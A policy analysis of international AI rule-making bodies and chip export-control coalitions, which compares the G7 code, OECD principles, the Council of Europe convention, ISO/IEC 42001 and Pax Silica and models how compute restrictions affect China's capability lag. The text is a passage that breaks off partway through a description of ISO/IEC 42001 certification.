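# International Standard-Setting and Export-Control Coalitions for AI: How Effective Each Is

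## Who makes AI rules, who controls chip supply, and what counts as success

Governments shape artificial intelligence (AI) across borders in two main ways. They write shared rules on how companies should build, test and sell AI systems, mostly through international organisations. They also coordinate who may buy advanced chips, the machines that make them, and the minerals that both require. A rule-making body is an organisation or forum that issues treaties, standards, codes or principles for AI, whether binding or not. A supply coalition is a group of countries that coordinates the supply of chips, chipmaking equipment or critical minerals by restricting exports, securing production among its members, or both.

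### What an AI model requires

A current AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust repeatedly as they process text, images and other data. This process, called training, can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months when the model is large. Running the finished model to answer questions also requires chips. The computing power used for training and running models is called compute. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time, and it usually requires the most compute.

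Epoch AI, a research institute, broke down the cost of developing four AI models from 2020 to 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Chips and other hardware made up 47–67% of the total, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. These shares may have changed since. Although energy is a small part of the cost, a developer still has to find a site with enough power, and Gemini Ultra needed an estimated 35 megawatts. By 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses at its peak, according to the *Research and Development* chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026).

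OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of it went on the final training runs that produce released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (text that models generate for other models to learn from) and basic research. A shortage of chips therefore limits a country's experiments as well as its finished models. But Epoch AI points out that a competitor that learns what works at the frontier could copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. Much of the argument over chip restrictions depends on which of these effects is larger.

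Data and staff are harder for governments to restrict than chips. Stanford HAI finds that synthetic data still cannot replace real data in the main phase of training, but that careful data selection can help a much smaller model compete. Pruning and curating the training data allowed OLMo 3.1 Think 32B to reach results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The United States still has more AI specialists than any other country, though the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. *Beyond Chips*, an analysis from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, observes that China is well supplied with data, factories and trained people. Compute is one of the few inputs that are both scarce and controllable through the supply chain, which is why governments that wanted to restrict an input chose chips.

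### Where the supply chain narrows

Several countries help make an AI chip, and at many stages one or two of them do nearly all the work. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish foreign-policy think tank, counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where a single region holds over 65% of the world market.

American companies dominate AI chip design. The American Action Forum, using Stanford's data, reports that Nvidia's chips supplied 67% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, Google's 18% and Amazon's 11%, while China's Huawei had a small but growing share. These shares are by chip designer and don't measure where the chips are or who uses them. Stanford HAI puts the world's total capacity at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, and finds that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

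The factories that make the designers' chips need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light. ASML, a Dutch company, is their only commercial supplier and has said it never shipped one to China, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*. The leading makers of other chipmaking equipment are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The American Action Forum puts the United States' share of the 2024 equipment market at 41% by value added, and Europe's and Japan's at 24% each. If any two of the three stayed out of an embargo, it could fail to cover a large part of the market.

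Chip fabrication is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has about 90% of the world's capacity for making advanced chips. TSMC also makes almost every leading AI chip. A TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025.

High-bandwidth memory, made of chips stacked in layers beside the processor, supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Its three makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC joins the memory and processor in a step called advanced packaging. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output, so Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main constraints on AI chip production that year. Memory has also become the most expensive part of an AI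 chip, rising from roughly half of component costs in early 2024 to about two-thirds by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

China holds the strong position in minerals. Rare earths are metals used in powerful magnets, which go into motors and precision machinery. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, China does 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and almost 90% of its refining. Refining is the main bottleneck, since ore from elsewhere often goes to China for processing. The International Energy Agency's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) reports that the top refiner's share fell slowly, from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, after new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia. When China restricted rare-earth exports in April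 2025, some carmakers cut or temporarily stopped production.

### The rule-making bodies

The bodies that write AI rules differ considerably in membership. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a joint series of standards on AI. A standard is an agreed technical or organisational specification that is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, one per country, rather than an intergovernmental organisation like the UN. Its American member is a private non-profit, while its Chinese member is a government agency. Industry experts do much of the drafting.

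The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) also writes technical standards, but it is a UN agency and its members are states. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, adopted AI principles in 2019. The EU later based its legal definition of an AI system largely on the OECD's. The G7, a forum of seven large advanced economies with no permanent staff, issued a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The code is soft law, meaning a commitment by states or firms that is not legally binding.

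The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has produced a treaty on AI. The EU plans to carry it out mainly through its own AI Act, according to declarations published by the Council of the EU (2025). The United Nations, which includes nearly every state, has opened a regular dialogue on AI governance. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions before the 2026 session, and that governments were the only group to put help with building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Several governments have founded public institutes that test frontier models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Nine countries and the EU linked theirs in an international network in November 2024 to compare methods and test models jointly.

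China belongs to ISO, the IEC, the ITU and the UN, but not to the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe or the international network of AI safety institutes. The bodies closest to the frontier developers in America and Europe therefore have no formal channel to the developers in Beijing and Hangzhou.

### The supply coalitions

An export control is a national law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users. Most controls on AI chips are US law. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it has revised the rules repeatedly since. The US also claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer may need an American licence.

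Allies have matched these controls only in part. The Dutch government restricted lithography exports in 2023 and later expanded the restrictions, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *ASML Delivers Record 2025 Profit as AI Driven Chip Demand Accelerates*. Japan also restricted several kinds of chipmaking equipment in 2023. But American controls have historically been stricter than those of Europe and Asia, and the American Action Forum argues that this lets foreign companies fill the gap American suppliers leave. No treaty binds these governments to the arrangement, and each issues licences under its own law and may change its policy.

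Older coalitions had more structure. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a joint embargo on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded it in 1996, keeps common lists of sensitive goods. But it decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so it is a poor place to agree on new chip controls.

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists seven founding signatories in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. An early account by the Elcano Royal Institute also counted the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, including the EU, which joined in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica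 declaration*, 2026).

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a political declaration in which the parties affirm, recognise, encourage and "endeavor", but take on no enforceable duties. It has no list of goods and no licensing rule, and the word "export" does not appear in it. The closest it comes to export control is a sentence on the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies", which leaves those policies in national law. The EU joined partly to secure its own supply. Agence Europe reported that the Commission planned to ask Washington to confirm that Europe would get advanced chips without export restrictions.

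Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026 to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026).

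### Output, outcome and impact

Political scientists who study environmental treaties distinguish three levels of effectiveness that apply equally well to AI. Output means a rule or restriction exists. Outcome means firms or states change their behaviour because of it. Impact means the risk or capability changes. Evidence gets scarcer from output to impact, and it is easy to claim success at a level nobody has measured.

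In October 2023, the G7 leaders published a code of conduct asking developers to look for dangerous flaws in their AI models before and after release. The published code is the output, and it is easy to confirm. An outcome would be a developer running a test it would otherwise have skipped, or holding back a model that failed one. A company that pledges support but tests exactly as before adds nothing. An impact would be fewer people harmed by AI or a lower chance of catastrophe, which can't be determined from a list of participating companies.

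The American restriction on high-bandwidth memory can be judged the same way. Its output is a December 2024 rule requiring licences for sales to China. There is decent evidence of an outcome. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in that month alone, and that the new controls then effectively closed the Chinese market. However, American chip designers were sharply increasing their own purchases at the time and took nearly all the supply in the second half of 2025, so they might have outbid Chinese customers for some of the memory even without the controls. The December shipments also look like stockpiling, which would have reduced the controls' effect for a while.

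The impact of an export control would be a reduction in what Chinese developers can build or run. Measuring it requires comparing China's actual progress with what would have happened without the restriction. Researchers can't observe this counterfactual directly, so they estimate it from trends, comparison groups or models of the industry. Each method rests on assumptions that a critic can fairly reject.

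### Safer AI and relative advantage

The G7 code and the memory control also have different purposes. A government may want AI to be safer, so that systems cause fewer accidents and fewer people use them to do serious harm. Or it may want relative advantage, so that its own country's AI stays ahead of a rival's. People confuse these goals partly because "national security" covers both.

A single measure can succeed at one aim and fail at the other. If the memory control sets Chinese laboratories back by a year, it succeeds by the standard of relative advantage. But it does not change how any laboratory, Chinese or American, tests its models, and AI is no safer if American companies spend the extra year racing each other. If every large developer in both countries seriously adopted the G7 code's tests, AI would probably become safer. The gap between the two countries would stay about the same,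 however, so the code would fail by the standard of relative advantage.

The aims are linked. A country with a comfortable lead can more easily delay a release to do more testing, and a country under embargo has less reason to agree to shared rules. But these are claims about how governments and companies will respond to a lead or a grievance, and they need their own evidence.

Keeping a lead over China is also a different goal from denying it chips. In December 2025 Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a strong chip one generation behind the newest, to approved Chinese customers. The Elcano Royal Institute reads this as a policy of keeping a "moving gap", in which income from the older chip pays for the next one, so China gets better hardware but remains behind. On that reading, looser controls could still preserve the American lead. It is hard to see how they would improve safety,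 especially since the institute expects the first H200s in China to go to military uses.

Pax Silica now addresses regulation as well as supply. In June 2026, nearly three dozen countries signed a declaration under the initiative that commits them to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration on regulatory policy* (2026). This is apparently the AI Opportunity Statement, for which ITIF counts 35 signatories. A government that joins Pax Silica to secure its chip supply does nothing for safety by joining, and one that also signs the declaration promises to limit its use of regulation, one of the main tools for safety. A country with light regulation can still have careful developers.

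### Dates, October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. |
| July–September 2023 | Japan and then the Netherlands bring in their own controls on chipmaking equipment. |
| October 2023 | The G7 publishes a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. |
| December 2023 | ISO and the IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. |
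| September 2024 | The Council of Europe opens its AI treaty for signature. |
| November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU launch the international network of government AI institutes. |
| December 2024 | The United States extends its controls to high-bandwidth memory. |
| April 2025 | China restricts exports of rare earths. |
| December 2025 | Seven countries sign the Pax Silica Declaration. |
| December 2025 | The United States allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. |
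| June 2026 | The EU signs the Pax Silica Declaration. |
| November 2026 | Ten countries sign the San Francisco Declaration. |

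## What theory predicts about shared rules and shared restrictions

Whether a shared rule changes behaviour depends largely on what each side could gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps distinguish rules that states keep for their own benefit from rules they are tempted to break.

### Two games

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose a format for the documents that describe an AI system's data and test results. Their companies sell in both countries. If the formats match, one set of documents serves both markets and each state gets a payoff of 2. If they differ, companies do the paperwork twice and each state gets 0. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

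| | B chooses format X | B chooses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses format X** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses format Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Once both states use X, a state that switches to Y sees its payoff fall from 2 to 0. The same happens to a state that switches to X once both use Y, so either standard is self-enforcing once adopted. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The states may still argue for years over which format to adopt, especially if A's companies already use X and B's already use Y. But the state that loses the argument still does better with the other's format than with one nobody else reads.

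Now suppose each state can hold back its most powerful models until they pass demanding safety tests, or race to release them.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

States A and B each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, so both prefer mutual restraint. But A does better by racing whether B holds back (5 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). B faces the same choice, so both race. This restraint dilemma is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to hold back does not by itself change the payoffs.

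If every state that races pays a penalty p, racing against a restrained rival yields 5 − p, while restraint yields 3, so restraint is better only when p is above 2. Against a racing rival, racing yields 1 − p and restraint yields 0, so restraint is better when p is above 1. A penalty above 2 therefore makes restraint the better choice whatever the other state does. With a penalty of 1.5, each state would want to race if the other held back, and one of them probably would race.

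The penalty must also depend on behaviour. An embargo that lowers B's payoff by 2.5 regardless of what B does leaves it with 2.5 for racing against a restrained rival and 0.5 for holding back, so B still races. Someone also has to detect violations, and if inspectors catch only half of them, the penalty has to exceed 4.

States deal with each other repeatedly, so they can deter violations by threatening to stop cooperating. If A responds to a violation by racing forever, B gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later year. This threat is enough to deter B if B values each year at least half as much as the year before. It may not be enough in AI, because a government that expects a short lead to be decisive has little reason to worry about later retaliation.

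Shared definitions, documentation formats and methods of reporting tests mostly resemble the coordination game, while limits on training and delays to release resemble the restraint dilemma. Many rules combine the two. Competing companies may both benefit from reporting a test in the same way, but a company that withholds a model after a bad result loses sales to one that doesn't.

Companies have recently discussed limits of their own. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's response to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that each company commit not to cross common limits until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. One measure for the limits would be pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. But pretraining loss does not measure what the model learns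 later through reinforcement learning, including how to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within a loss limit while its models became more capable, and its rivals would have trouble agreeing on what counted as a violation.

### The case for common formats

Common formats are useful even if nobody enforces them. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the same AI system may count as low risk in one country and high risk in another, so its developer has to repeat assessments for each market. Large companies can absorb the cost more easily than small ones, and the differences between countries' rules act as a trade barrier. The paper proposes attaching a machine-readable label to each system, with its bias, energy use and data sources listed in a fixed form. For example, developers would report at least one measure of fairness overall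 and one for subgroups. Each country could apply its own legal thresholds to the same label.

Comparable reports would also make it easier to check who was following a stricter rule. But the proposed label covers bias, energy and data sources, which do not measure dangerous capability, so it would be of little help in policing limits on the most advanced AI systems.

The paper's own precedents had some enforcement behind them. Companies used the information-security standard ISO 27001 to help comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which carries large fines. The software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, spread through a US executive order and government purchasing rules, so a supplier that ignored it risked losing the government as a customer. These cases show that a technical standard can spread without an international agreement, but they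 are weaker evidence that it can spread without any pressure.

Wasi and colleagues also accept that AI is harder to standardise than information security. ISO 27001 covers how an organisation manages its information, whereas an AI label would have to describe how a model behaves, which may change with untested inputs. Large companies can also shape a standard so that smaller competitors can't afford to meet it. A common format is still likely to save most of its users money, a modest benefit that requires no enforcement.

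### When compliance proves little

In the early 1990s several political scientists and lawyers, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, found that states kept most of their treaties even though other states rarely punished violations. They concluded that talks, technical help and transparency secured compliance better than sanctions did. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) largely accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. They argued that states choose which treaties to make and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

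The paper compares treaties to school orchestras. A school-board member counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She finds equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals waste money, without checking whether the orchestras that rehearse less have switched to easier music.

A treaty's "depth of cooperation" is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States gain little by cheating on a shallow rule. In the restraint dilemma above, a rule that moved both states a tenth of the way from racing to restraint might give each a payoff of 1.2. A state that cheated would get 1.4, so a penalty of just over 0.2 would deter it.

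Deeper rules need stronger penalties, and the penalties may have to grow faster than the benefits. In an example from Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

Arms control offers some support for the argument. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at existing levels, including those the Soviet Union was already building. SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its parties broke it more often. One Japanese cruiser, for example, exceeded its announced size by 20%. Trade rules became deeper and better enforced at the same time. The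 World Trade Organization authorises retaliation unless its members unanimously object, while under the previous system the accused country could veto it.

There are exceptions. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of weapons, and the later START agreement cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30%, both without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties may have been shallower than they look, because the Soviet political system was ending, so its past behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done next. That may be right, but it exposes a weakness in the theory. Because depth depends on a counterfactual that no one can observe, a sceptic can explain away almost any success by calling the treaty shallow. They also concede that their argument is much weaker if few important problems are restraint dilemmas.

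If every signatory of an AI code follows it, the code may have changed their behaviour, or it may only have described what they already did. Better evidence would come from comparing their behaviour before and after signing, or comparing them with similar developers that didn't sign.

### How chokepoints work and why they weaken

Global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs because a new user usually gains most by joining the system that others already use. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that a state with authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways. It can gather information about what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can use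 its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

To use a hub to monitor or exclude others, a state needs control of the territory where the hub sits and laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman find that the United States and its allies could monitor and exclude users of SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. On the internet, the United States could monitor a great deal of traffic but lacked the institutions to make American companies cut other states off.

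In the chip supply chain, the United States can regulate Nvidia directly, but to restrict ASML and TSMC it must rely on allied cooperation or its claim of legal authority over foreign-made goods. China has its own chokepoint in rare-earth refining.

Suppliers may all prefer an embargo to everyone selling to the target, but each does best if it sells while the others refuse. An embargo without penalties or compensation is therefore likely to leak or narrow over time. Farrell and Newman think the most plausible way for the United States to lose its network power quickly is for allies to defect, because allies control important hubs or could build alternatives. They note that European officials began exploring financial channels outside the American system after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018.

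The target can also replace what it has lost. When the US government cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, the Chinese government reconsidered the country's dependence on foreign chips. An embargo makes domestic substitutes more attractive even when they are worse, and it removes the foreign competition that might have kept their makers small. It also makes monitoring harder, because the United States can no longer observe a buyer as easily through a network the buyer has left.

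How quickly this happens is much less clear. Farrell and Newman expect networks to resist change in the short to medium term and users to leave only when the disadvantages of staying outweigh the benefits, but they don't forecast precisely what rivals will do. A chokepoint could matter a great deal in AI if it takes twenty years to replace, but might not if it takes three.

### How much delay a compute shortage causes

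Even if a restriction holds, the target usually keeps some compute. How long the restriction delays the target depends on how fast the technology is advancing. Effective compute is hardware compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer can double it with twice as many chips or with algorithms that need half as many.

Suppose a leader's effective compute grows G-fold each year and a follower always has 1/k as much. After L years the follower's effective compute has grown by a factor of G^L. It reaches the level where the leader began when G^L = k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the capability lag in years:

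L = ln k / ln G

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports an estimate that the United States has roughly ten times China's compute, so k is 10. If hardware grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve sixfold a year, both illustrative rates, then G is 4 × 6 = 24. The lag is ln k / ln G = 2.30 / 3.18 = 0.72 years, or about 8.7 months.

The estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It measures how much capability rose with training compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, each built with a common recipe, and attributes the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better algorithms. Sixfold is the central estimate, but the three families gave a range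 from no reduction to fiftyfold.

| Annual growth in effective compute (G) | Lag if k = 5 | Lag if k = 10 | Lag if k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (hardware only) | 13.9 months | 19.9 months | 25.9 months |
| 24 (sixfold algorithmic gain) | 6.1 months | 8.7 months | 11.3 months |
| 200 (fiftyfold algorithmic gain) | 3.6 months | 5.2 months | 6.8 months |

The hardware growth rate affects the lag less. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year and that the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold. With k = 10 and a sixfold algorithmic gain, those rates give lags of 8.1 and 10.2 months.

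The lag depends on the logarithm of k, so large differences in chips produce fairly small differences in time. Doubling k from 10 to 20 adds only 2.6 months when G is 24. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. On a fixed budget, that would multiply k by 1.6 and add about 1.8 months to the lag that would exist without sanctions.

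A short lag can still mean a substantial gap in capability. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, a developer with a tenth of the compute scores about 0.39 points lower, while the frontier rises by 0.55 points a year. At that rate, the lag is 8.4 months, close to the formula's result, though the two calculations use much of the same data. Faster progress shortens the lag because the follower gains the same number of points sooner.

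*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of progress in compute efficiency. Under the access effect, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, each developer gets more from the same investment, so the largest investors stay ahead. Dangerous capabilities would therefore probably appear first among the leaders and then spread. A lag between the leaders and other developers improves safety only if someone uses that time to build defences.

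### Where the formula could be wrong

The formula assumes that the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's stays constant. If it does, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level equals the time the follower will need to reach the leader's. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps and notes that published figures usually give the backward-looking one. But growth rates differ between developers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If a leader's hardware grew fourfold a year and a follower's threefold, and both used the same algorithms, the backward-looking gap would lengthen by about 1.1 months each year.

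National chip totals may also give the wrong k. The AI Futures Project expects China to be only three to six months behind despite an American advantage of about five to one, and notes that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. A country with a small national total could still have a strong model if it concentrated its chips in one laboratory.

A larger uncertainty is whether the follower gets the same benefit from new algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates why it might not with invented numbers, in which a technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a real case in the Transformer, the design behind current language models.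 An older design, the LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. If all algorithmic gains depended on scale in this way, the follower would have to match the leader's hardware before matching its models, and the lag would return to about 20 months.

That is an extreme case, and the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the results for large models are extrapolations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation, that researchers developed methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If so, Chinese developers with fewer chips would have good reason to look for methods suited to smaller runs.

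Secrecy would lengthen the lag as well. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the rate of software progress as depending on research labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. A follower with equal labour and a tenth of the compute would make progress on its own at about 35% of the leader's rate. If it could learn nothing from the leader, its lag would grow by more than four months every year. But followers benefit from published research and espionage, and they can download open-weight models instead of training their own.

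Finally, the formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, but better data or more skilled staff could shorten the lag. It also covers only a country's best model, not how many copies the country can run. RAND compares AI systems to virtual employees and argues that a country with ten times the compute can put proportionally more of them to work. A tenfold shortage could therefore delay a country's best model by less than nine months but leave it able to run only a tenth as many copies.

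### Predictions to test

If choosing technical formats is a coordination game, companies that trade across borders should adopt common formats without much pressure, and most disputes should be about whose format to use. Rules that require costly restraint but carry no penalty should either change behavior little or be broken often. The theory would be hard to defend if several competing developers delayed profitable models because of such a rule, especially if they had shown no earlier sign of planning a delay.

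The theory predicts that supply coalitions will have the most trouble where a member gives up large sales and gets little in return. That member's controls should be narrower than Washington's or come later, and China should invest more in substitutes each time controls tighten. If allied controls stayed closely aligned for years without American pressure or compensation, the restraint dilemma would describe the coalition poorly.

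China's capability lag should be months rather than many years, and moderate changes in chip policy should barely change it. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months, which is in the expected range, but several combinations of k and G would produce that figure, so changes in the lag over time are a better test. If the lag grew towards 20 months, that would suggest China was getting little benefit from algorithmic progress elsewhere. If it shrank while the compute ratio stayed the same, copying, better data or a concentration of chips in fewer laboratories would be more likely explanations. The restrictions should affect how much AI China can run more than how good its best model is.

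Chip restrictions should lead to more careful testing only if access to chips or markets depends on it.

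## Treaties, standards and timetables: what rule-making bodies have produced

International bodies have written many rules for AI since 2019, most of them voluntary. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI counted over 40 types of governance instrument worldwide and found that governance is largely voluntary and happens mostly inside companies. The main international instruments differ in whom they bind, what they require or recommend, and who checks compliance.

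| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it asks for | Who checks | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it, once it is in force | Risk assessment, documentation, some testing | National overseers; reports to the other parties | Five years from first study to adoption |
| OECD AI Principles | Nobody legally | Robust, transparent and accountable AI | Nobody | Under a year |
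| G7 code of conduct | Nobody legally | Testing, security, public reporting, care with data | Developers report on themselves | Five months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose it or accept it in a contract | A system for managing AI risks | Private auditors | Six years from the founding of the committee |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Nobody | Nothing of developers; they supply evidence and a forum | Nobody | 22 months from decision to first session |
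| Convention 108+ | States that ratify it, once it is in force | Lawful and proportionate use of personal data | National data-protection authorities | Open since 2018 |
| Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules | Companies that seek certification | Privacy safeguards when data crosses borders | Approved private certifiers and national regulators | Three years from new forum to first certificates |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Organisations that choose it | Measurement and management of data quality | Nobody, unless a customer asks | First five parts in 2024–2025 |

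None of these instruments names a level of dangerous capability above which a developer must not release a model.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe adopted its AI convention in May 2024, about two years after drafting began and five years after it first explored the idea, according to Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty*. The council's 46 member states drafted it with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan.

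The treaty, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature that September, requires each country to "adopt or maintain" measures that identify and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include monitoring, written records and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use. The words "or maintain" mean that a country whose laws already do these things need not change anything. By Downs and colleagues' measure of depth, the convention is shallow for the EU, which will apply it to companies through an AI Act it had already passed.

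The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each country may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles, and Ukraine has chosen to take other measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A laboratory's most capable internal model would therefore usually be exempt until its release.

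Each country must appoint an independent body to oversee compliance at home and report to the other parties within two years of joining. If two countries disagree about what the convention requires, they negotiate. The convention has no court or penalties of its own.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, which the EU deposited on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a Council of Europe member state, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. It enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait that starts with the fifth ratification, so it could not do so before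 February 2027. The United States and the United Kingdom signed on the day it opened for signature but had not ratified it more than two years later.

### Principles and a code for developers

Soft law moved faster. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, less than a year after its expert group first met. Under the principles, AI systems should be robust, secure and transparent, and the people who build and run them should be accountable for how they work. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. In June 2019 the G20 endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's, so China, which belongs to the G20 but not the OECD, has accepted the general ideas. But no one inspects countries for compliance, and the principles are general enough that nearly any government could say it follows them.

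The G7's code is more specific and addresses developers directly. It took five months, from the Hiroshima summit in May 2023 to publication that October. Its 11 actions include testing models before release, watching for misuse afterwards, protecting model parameters from theft and publishing what a model can and cannot do. Another action asks developers to manage data quality, reduce harmful bias, and protect personal data and intellectual property, but the code gives no measure for any of these.

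Since 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' own answers to a questionnaire about the code. According to Brookings, the G7 updated this reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the Évian summit the next month did not mention the process. Only an outside audit could show whether companies do what they report.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard that specifies how an organisation should make and record decisions about AI, much as ISO 27001 does for information security. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, could seek a certificate.

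The company first decides which products, offices and activities the system will cover. Its managers adopt an AI policy and name the people responsible for carrying it out. The company then sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, lists the ways the software could go wrong and decides what to do about each. It also has to assess how the software could affect applicants and society, for example by ranking women lower than equally qualified men.

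Next the company compares its plans with 38 controls in an annex to the standard. Several concern data, including how the company obtains and prepares it, where it came from and how good it is. The company writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it has chosen and justifies leaving out the rest. It then runs the software under these rules, keeps records, audits itself, presents the results to senior managers and corrects the problems it finds before starting the cycle again.

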